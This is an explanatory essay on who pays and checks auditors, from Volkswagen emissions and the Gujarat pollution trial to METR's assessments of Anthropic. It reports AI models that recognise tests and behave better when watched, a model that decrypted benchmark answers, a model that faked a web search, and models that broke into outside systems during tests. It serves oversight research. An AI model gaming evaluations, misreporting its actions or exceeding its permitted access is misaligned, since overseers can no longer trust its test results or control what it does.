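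The road test also has known limits on temperature, altitude and driving style. *On-road Emissions of Passenger Cars Beyond the Boundary Conditions of the Real-Driving Emissions Test* (Suarez-Bertoa et al., 2019) found that some cars emitted considerably more outside those limits. Manufacturers can exploit this without secret software by designing the exhaust system to work well within the test's limits and saving money on its performance outside them.

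### Why known tests invite gaming

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Volkswagen's engineers illegally exploited a known test, while a bank could lower its capital requirements through many small, individually defensible choices. In both industries, the company knew exactly which measurement would count, and a great deal of money depended on it.

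The useful checks measured what the company had measured, but under conditions it had not prepared for. The researchers in West Virginia measured exhaust from the same cars on the road. Behn and colleagues looked at whether borrowers later defaulted. Neither group needed to understand the technology as well as the companies they were checking.

Such checks take little effort only when the outcome is easy to observe. Anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust, and a bad loan usually becomes apparent within a few years. A regulator cannot wait for an AI catastrophe to find out whether a developer measured its risk correctly, and it cannot rent a model that the developer uses only internally.

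AI developers have similar incentives to prepare for a known test. In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, and no law required the two versions to match, but anyone choosing a model by its rank would have been misled. An outsider could discover the difference by testing the public version.

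### AI models that recognise tests

With AI, the product may recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to estimate the chance that each was a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. The models did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on transcripts of chats.

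A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) studied OpenAI models trained to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training reduced covert actions by o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to make the models more aware of testing, and more common when they made the models less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

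Anthropic obtained similar evidence from inside a model. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. It still behaved better than earlier models in many of these tests, so most of its good conduct did not seem to depend on knowing it was being tested. This method requires access to the model's internal workings, which few regulators have.

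By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was interfering with outside evaluation. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, describes a preliminary assessment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo saw no flagrant misconduct, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. In March, Anthropic reported that the same model had twice identified the web-research benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

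These studies mostly count what models write, so they may miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. They can also err the other way, because a model that writes "this may be a test" might have behaved the same way regardless. A falling rate of such remarks could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model still recognises them but mentions it less often.

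The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine a model on real work. In late 2025 OpenAI described a method of replaying past user conversations, with identifying details removed, and letting a new model write the next answer. Its models were less likely to identify these conversations as tests. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which OpenAI had not been looking for. But OpenAI holds the conversations, so an outside regulator would need legal access to them or would have to let the company run the test.

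### The model's behaviour and the company's intent

Volkswagen's software behaved differently during emissions tests because people at the company designed it to. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use because its training data described AI testing or because its training tasks resembled tests. Its developer might be trying to prevent this. A difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use is therefore not evidence of fraud by the developer.

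But the developer still gains if the model looks safer than it is, and the developer may not be eager to investigate. An official without machine-learning skills can ask when the developer first saw signs that the model recognized it was being tested, whether it measured their effect, and whether it disclosed the result with its safety claim. The developer's internal messages would be better evidence of its intent than anything the model writes.

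A developer could also deliberately treat evaluators differently, for example by applying stricter filters to their accounts. To detect this, a regulator could buy ordinary accounts under other names and send the same prompts through those and its official account. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests from the official account but only 85% from ordinary ones. About 380 prompts through each type would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The regulator would need legal permission, because developers normally forbid such requests and may close the accounts. This check would miss a model that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test prompt, so some prompts should come from real misuse and none should be public.

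American emissions law lets regulators act before establishing intent. It defines a "defeat device" mainly by its effect, as a device that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions such as protecting the engine. An AI rule could similarly invalidate a safety claim if the model behaves materially worse in ordinary use than in the tests behind the claim. The developer would have to correct the claim or restrict the model, whatever the cause, and prosecutors could decide separately whether anyone had lied.

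## Who chooses and pays the outside auditor

In most industries, companies hire the people who check them, although Volkswagen and the German banks did not hire the researchers who exposed problems with their figures. A regulator that cannot run every test often requires each company to appoint a third-party auditor, an organisation separate from both the company and the regulator, to check the company's claims. The arrangement is called auditee-pays when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

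An auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other, and the two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Auditors can be biased without being bribed. Some psychologists think that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

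Competition can make the conflict of interest worse, because a company with something to hide needs to find only one lenient auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 5% chance of being lenient, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is lenient is 19% in a market with four auditors and 88% in a market with 42. Honest auditors then lose business, partly because an auditor who has agreed on the result in advance can skip the measurements and charge less.

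Competition can also help honest auditors if customers, investors or regulators notice which auditors are accurate. A company that follows the rules would then pay more for an auditor with a reputation for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in the corrupt audit market they studied, but it was not enough to keep the auditors there honest.

### The trial in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, the most polluting plants must submit an audit based on three visits, during which the auditor measures pollutants in their waste water and air. Among other safeguards, the court barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the state's pollution board to strike off auditors who filed false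 reports.

Before the trial, the board, the auditors and the plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

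The trial covered all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. From 2009, a random 233 of them followed new rules for two years:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. This covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
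4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants still chose and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

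Under the old rules, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. The clearest example was airborne particles, which were limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the back-checks showed that 59% were above it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
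| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Accurate readings might also bunch just below a limit, either because plants cleaned up just enough to comply or because a captured regulator set a limit that the industry could barely meet. In either case, the back-checks would have bunched there too, but they did not.

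The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The reduction therefore did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, instead reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations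 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was most willing to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

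### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test each rule alone, and they expected the rules to depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor, and the auditor could keep the higher fee without doing more work.

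The evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, is weaker. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after engineers had back-checked one of their clients, which suggests that they feared further checks.

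The money came from funds raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether an industry would accept a levy. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a longer period. They tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the estimate depends on uncertain figures for the harm that pollution causes.

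Gujarat's pollution board approved similar rules for the whole state in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Plants now pay a fixed price, and software assigns the auditor. A company can therefore pay for an audit without controlling it, if it cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that companies assign themselves, so some companies may still be able to choose their auditor. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report is final. That could correct a false audit, but it could also let a corrupt official overrule an honest auditor.

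### The certifier that did not check the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

Under EU law, PIP needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. It hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland (Taylor Wessing, 2017), which approved its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived. French health officials found the gel in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing.

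TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice largely agreed, ruling that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if evidence suggested a device might not comply.

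National courts then disagreed about whether TÜV had missed such evidence. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. If a factory needed 30 tonnes of gel for its yearly output and had invoices for only ten, any official could find the gap with simple arithmetic, without knowing any chemistry, and ask where the rest came from.

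German courts rejected all of the more than 240 claims against TÜV Rheinland, according to the company's own account, *PIP breast implants* (2023). Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that French criminal courts also recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. There is therefore no proof that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its fee. An auditor paid by the state could also have missed the industrial gel in PIP's implants if the law had required it to check only the paperwork and to announce its visits.

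Manufacturers could nevertheless shop for a lenient certifier. In 2012 reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph made up a hip implant with the flaws of one that had already been recalled, and found at least one certifier ready to approve it. The EU has since introduced surprise inspections and barred manufacturers from applying to several certifiers at once for the same assessment, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

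### Public inspectors for private auditors

Another option is to let companies keep paying their auditors, but to inspect the auditors. The US Congress did this in 2002, after huge accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. A public company still pays its own auditor, but its independent directors must choose the firm. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so.

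Some studies suggest that inspections improved audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries whose governments barred PCAOB inspections. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. But countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't.

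In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began. That suggests investors trusted the accounts more, but investors may misjudge which audits are good.

The board's recent results are harder to interpret. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in six of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, calls the continued decline in deficiencies "meaningful progress" in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that the drop at the four largest firms was due to chance,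 and asks whether the audits improved or the inspections changed.

Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that the board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 after 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. He wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments to identify risky clients, which he says could let them inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). In June the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

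None of this proves that the inspectors have become lenient. The board could find out by having its current inspectors review a random sample of audits from several years ago, without seeing their predecessors' conclusions. If they found far fewer faults than their predecessors did, the inspections would have changed.

A levy on public companies and stockbrokers funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), so an audit firm cannot cut off its money after a harsh inspection. The board still depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. Canadian Accountant reports that the latest levy was $306 million, down 18.4%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board approved the new budget and plans to overhaul inspections in November, and that the SEC has yet to approve the budget.

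### Four possible payers

| Payer | Who would choose the auditor | Why the payer might want the truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Usually the company | To convince customers and investors | A lenient auditor is worth more to a company with something to hide |
| A regulator's pool, funded by a levy | The regulator, or a random draw | To know where to enforce the rules | The regulator must be able to check the auditors |
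| The state, from taxes | A public body | To protect the public | Tight budgets and political pressure |
| An insurer | The insurer | To avoid paying claims | It has little interest in harm it would not pay for |

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for a central pool, but it supports one only in combination with random assignment and back-checks. A non-specialist regulator can use such a pool because it can hire others to do the back-checks, as the researchers did with the engineering colleges. The pool also requires several competent auditors to choose from. If an auditor takes months to understand a company, replacing the auditor every year would waste much of that effort, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields.

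Paying auditors from taxes removes the audited company's influence but does not guarantee honesty or skill. Gujarat introduced private audits because government inspection had disappointed its High Court. State-paid auditors also find it hard to report failings that would embarrass a minister.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider insurers a natural choice to pay auditors, but they don't recommend any particular payer because there is so little evidence.

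### What steam boilers show about insurers

Steam boilers exploded so often in the nineteenth century that inspecting them became profitable. Factory owners in Manchester formed an association in the 1850s that sent engineers to inspect members' boilers, and English companies soon began to sell boiler insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866, a year after boiler explosions on the steamboat Sultana killed well over 1,000 people.

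The insurer's engineers examined a boiler before the insurer agreed to cover it, told the owner what to repair, and returned regularly to inspect it. If the owner ignored them, the insurer could refuse cover. The owner still chose the insurer and paid for the inspections through the premium, but a lenient insurer would eventually pay for the explosions it failed to prevent.

Suppose an explosion would cost the insurer $1 million, and inspection reduces the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Inspection saves the insurer an average of $800 a year, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. With thousands of similar boilers to compare, the insurer could also learn which faults mattered and whether its inspectors were finding them.

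Boilers became much safer, though better steel and stricter laws also contributed. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon adopted detailed boiler rules. American engineers published a national code in the following decade. Many US states now accept inspections by insurers' engineers, licensed by public authorities, in place of state inspections.

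This incentive is much weaker for catastrophes, because a policy pays only up to a limit. If the limit is *C* and the loss is *L*, an inspection that cuts the yearly probability of the loss by *d* is worth *d* × *L* to society but only *d* × min(*L*, *C*) to the insurer. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the policy pays up to $500 million, and better testing would cut the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The testing is worth $50 million a year to society and $250,000 to the insurer. The insurer would therefore refuse to pay $1 million for the testing, even though it is worth 50 times that to society.

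Raising the limit would help only if the insurer could pay. A catastrophe could bankrupt it, and one flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for many of its clients at once. The insurer also pays only when its client is legally liable, so it has little reason to look for harm that victims could not prove in court. Because no such catastrophe has happened, it cannot use past claims to judge its auditors. It may prefer to exclude the risk altogether, and Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have already sought permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

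Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the worst case, so since 1957 American law has limited reactor owners' liability for an accident. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. Above that, all reactor owners share the cost, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Beyond that total, neither the owners nor their insurers have to pay, and Congress would decide how to compensate the victims.

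## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

Outside assessment of frontier AI has begun without most of the protections that other industries added after audit failures. The developer chooses the assessor and decides what the assessor may see. Private contracts, which the public rarely sees, set the terms.

### Who the assessors are

The best-known assessor is METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named two other assessors, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into in July.

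METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment this year but got free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR therefore has no fee to lose, but it could lose access, which matters almost as much to an organisation that exists to examine AI companies from the inside. METR itself noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. Accenture does have a commercial tie to Anthropic. In December 2025 it announced a partnership under which it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model.

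Anthropic has quickly expanded METR's access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of the risk report and some other material. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under these terms.

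An assessor's request for records is sometimes enough to bring out new facts. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August, after staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a batch that the search had missed. An official who could not interpret the transcripts might get the same result by demanding a complete set.

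### October: was the risk from misalignment low?

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. On 20 October, METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". It had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced the new access, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

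METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

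A non-specialist regulator could learn a good deal from this. Competent readers found the conclusion plausible but the argument weak. The risk was considered low because of what July's models could not do. That reason would stop applying once models became more capable, and Anthropic had already released a newer model by the time METR published. An official needs no technical training to see that the finding is weak evidence about November's models. The regulator can also use the remark about monitoring to decide which records to request.

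For their review of Anthropic's internal report, Jurkovic and colleagues tested the report's reasoning but did not examine the company's models or monitoring logs. A regulator therefore could not learn from the review whether the report was true. If the report left out an incident, the review would have missed it too.

The lack of redactions is also limited reassurance, because a company with a veto can suppress a whole review without anyone outside knowing. Suppose ten honest assessors review a report, five are critical, and the company vetoes four of the critical reviews. The public then sees five favourable reviews and one critical one. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed any reviews. A regulator could ask each developer for a list of every outside assessment it has commissioned, including any it did not allow the assessor to publish.

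### November: how fast is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's second assessment examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Developers worry about this because a company whose models improve much faster than expected may not have time to make them safe. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

Anthropic argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which anyone with the survey responses could have spotted. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it agreed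 because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

By August, Anthropic was telling the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

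To investigate further, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

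The main measurement was simple. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one index. METR divided the index's rate of growth since October 2025 by its rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

acceleration = growth per month since October 2025 ÷ growth per month before

Anthropic's estimated rate of progress was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

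METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

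### What Anthropic withheld, and how it responded

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers when those conclusions depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

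That table may be the most useful page for regulators, because those with the power to demand documents could use it as a list of what to demand. A regulator could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report without machine-learning skill, and see that the public one was more reassuring.

But nobody outside could check the 80% estimate, or see whether the redacted evidence pointed to faster or slower progress than METR's headline figure. Releasing all the evidence might not have settled this, because METR wrote that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. An official could not tell from the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 whether the acceleration had passed two. And a faster rise in benchmark scores may not mean that models are improving equally fast at real work.

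Anthropic also dropped one check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Dropping it shows the weakness of voluntary access better than the redactions do. A company can have good reasons not to publish a number, but they don't explain why an assessor who already sees confidential data shouldn't see it.

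On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement therefore did not amount to accepting METR's suggestion that the July models might already have met the threshold. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because rapid progress may bring stricter safety duties under its own policy but also appeals to potential investors.

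Assessments of this kind are cheap compared with the sums at stake. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks would cost about $185,000 at IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per technical employee. Ten such assessments a year, two for each of five developers, would cost less than $2 million. It would be much harder to find people able to do them and to give those people a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

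### Four levels of assurance

One of METR's two assessments rested on a single document and the other on eleven weeks inside the company, but a reader might give them equal weight. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences clear. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word and how much of the company the audit covers.

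- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information that the company provides, and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. It also covers the company as a whole, including its security, internal use of models and safety decisions. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
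- AAL-3 goes further in both directions, so that the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to change the result.

The October review belongs at the first level. The November assessment came closer to the second because METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data. However, it covered only one question, and Anthropic could stop METR from pursuing part of it.

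Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish that the model it tested is the one in use, that the logs are complete and that the company has no undisclosed training run. Confirming that nothing is missing is far harder than checking what is there. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. An outside auditor would have to check those transcripts and also find out whether there were any others.

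One possible check is to measure how much computing a developer's chips have done and compare it with the developer's declared projects, much like comparing PIP's gel invoices with the number of implants it made. An auditor who found a large unexplained remainder would have reason to ask about it. But the auditor would need measurements that the company could not falsify, and secure ways to inspect extremely valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on such methods and pilot them.

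They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days. This would suit a non-specialist regulator, because an official can see that a finding covers version 5.0 with one set of filters and that the company now sells version 5.2 with another.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that carry out or promote AI assessments, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. That doesn't make the levels less useful, but a regulator should be careful about letting auditors decide which level their own work has reached.

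### Can outsiders this close to the industry be independent?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the people it assesses. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to stand aside. During the November assessment, a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

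METR's defenders can point out that it has criticized Anthropic's evidence, arithmetic and public wording. Yet in May, October and November it also agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low or very low. A regulator can't tell from the reviews alone whether the risk really was low or whether METR's staff share enough of the developers' outlook to find such conclusions natural. The regulator could ask assessors from another background, such as nuclear safety or military cybersecurity, to examine the same evidence.

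Few assessors know enough about AI, and this shortage makes agreement among them less informative. METR also helps the AI Office and the UK institute, so a regulator that asks for a second opinion may get METR's opinion again. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations form consortia to cover all the necessary skills, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Waiting periods would make the shortage worse at first.

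An audit can also reassure people more than it should. Many readers will remember that METR agreed the risk was low but forget that it thought the evidence inadequate. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game the process.

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that verification should be the main aim of outside assessment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure the danger. It concludes that assessors should investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside experts can reach their own conclusions and tell which assessors are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

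Brundage and colleagues accept the need for transparency but think it cannot be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. METR's November assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, supports both positions. METR had to leave out most of the key evidence for its conclusions, so readers had to trust its judgement. A regulator with legal access could partly avoid this problem by reading the full version in confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

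### What the law requires so far

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement. Leading developers have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but this commitment is voluntary.

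The EU comes closer to requiring audits. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds that independent outsiders should also evaluate these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. With so few assessors available, the second exception could matter a great deal.

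New York City has required audits of a much simpler kind of AI since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them for racial and sex bias each year, and must publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers can largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply, so when an audit is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. A law on frontier AI could avoid this problem by using a measurable criterion, such as computing power used, to define which companies it covers.

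### Designs that would help a regulator

Four proposals would change who chooses the assessors and who checks them.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who checks the assessor | Main weakness |
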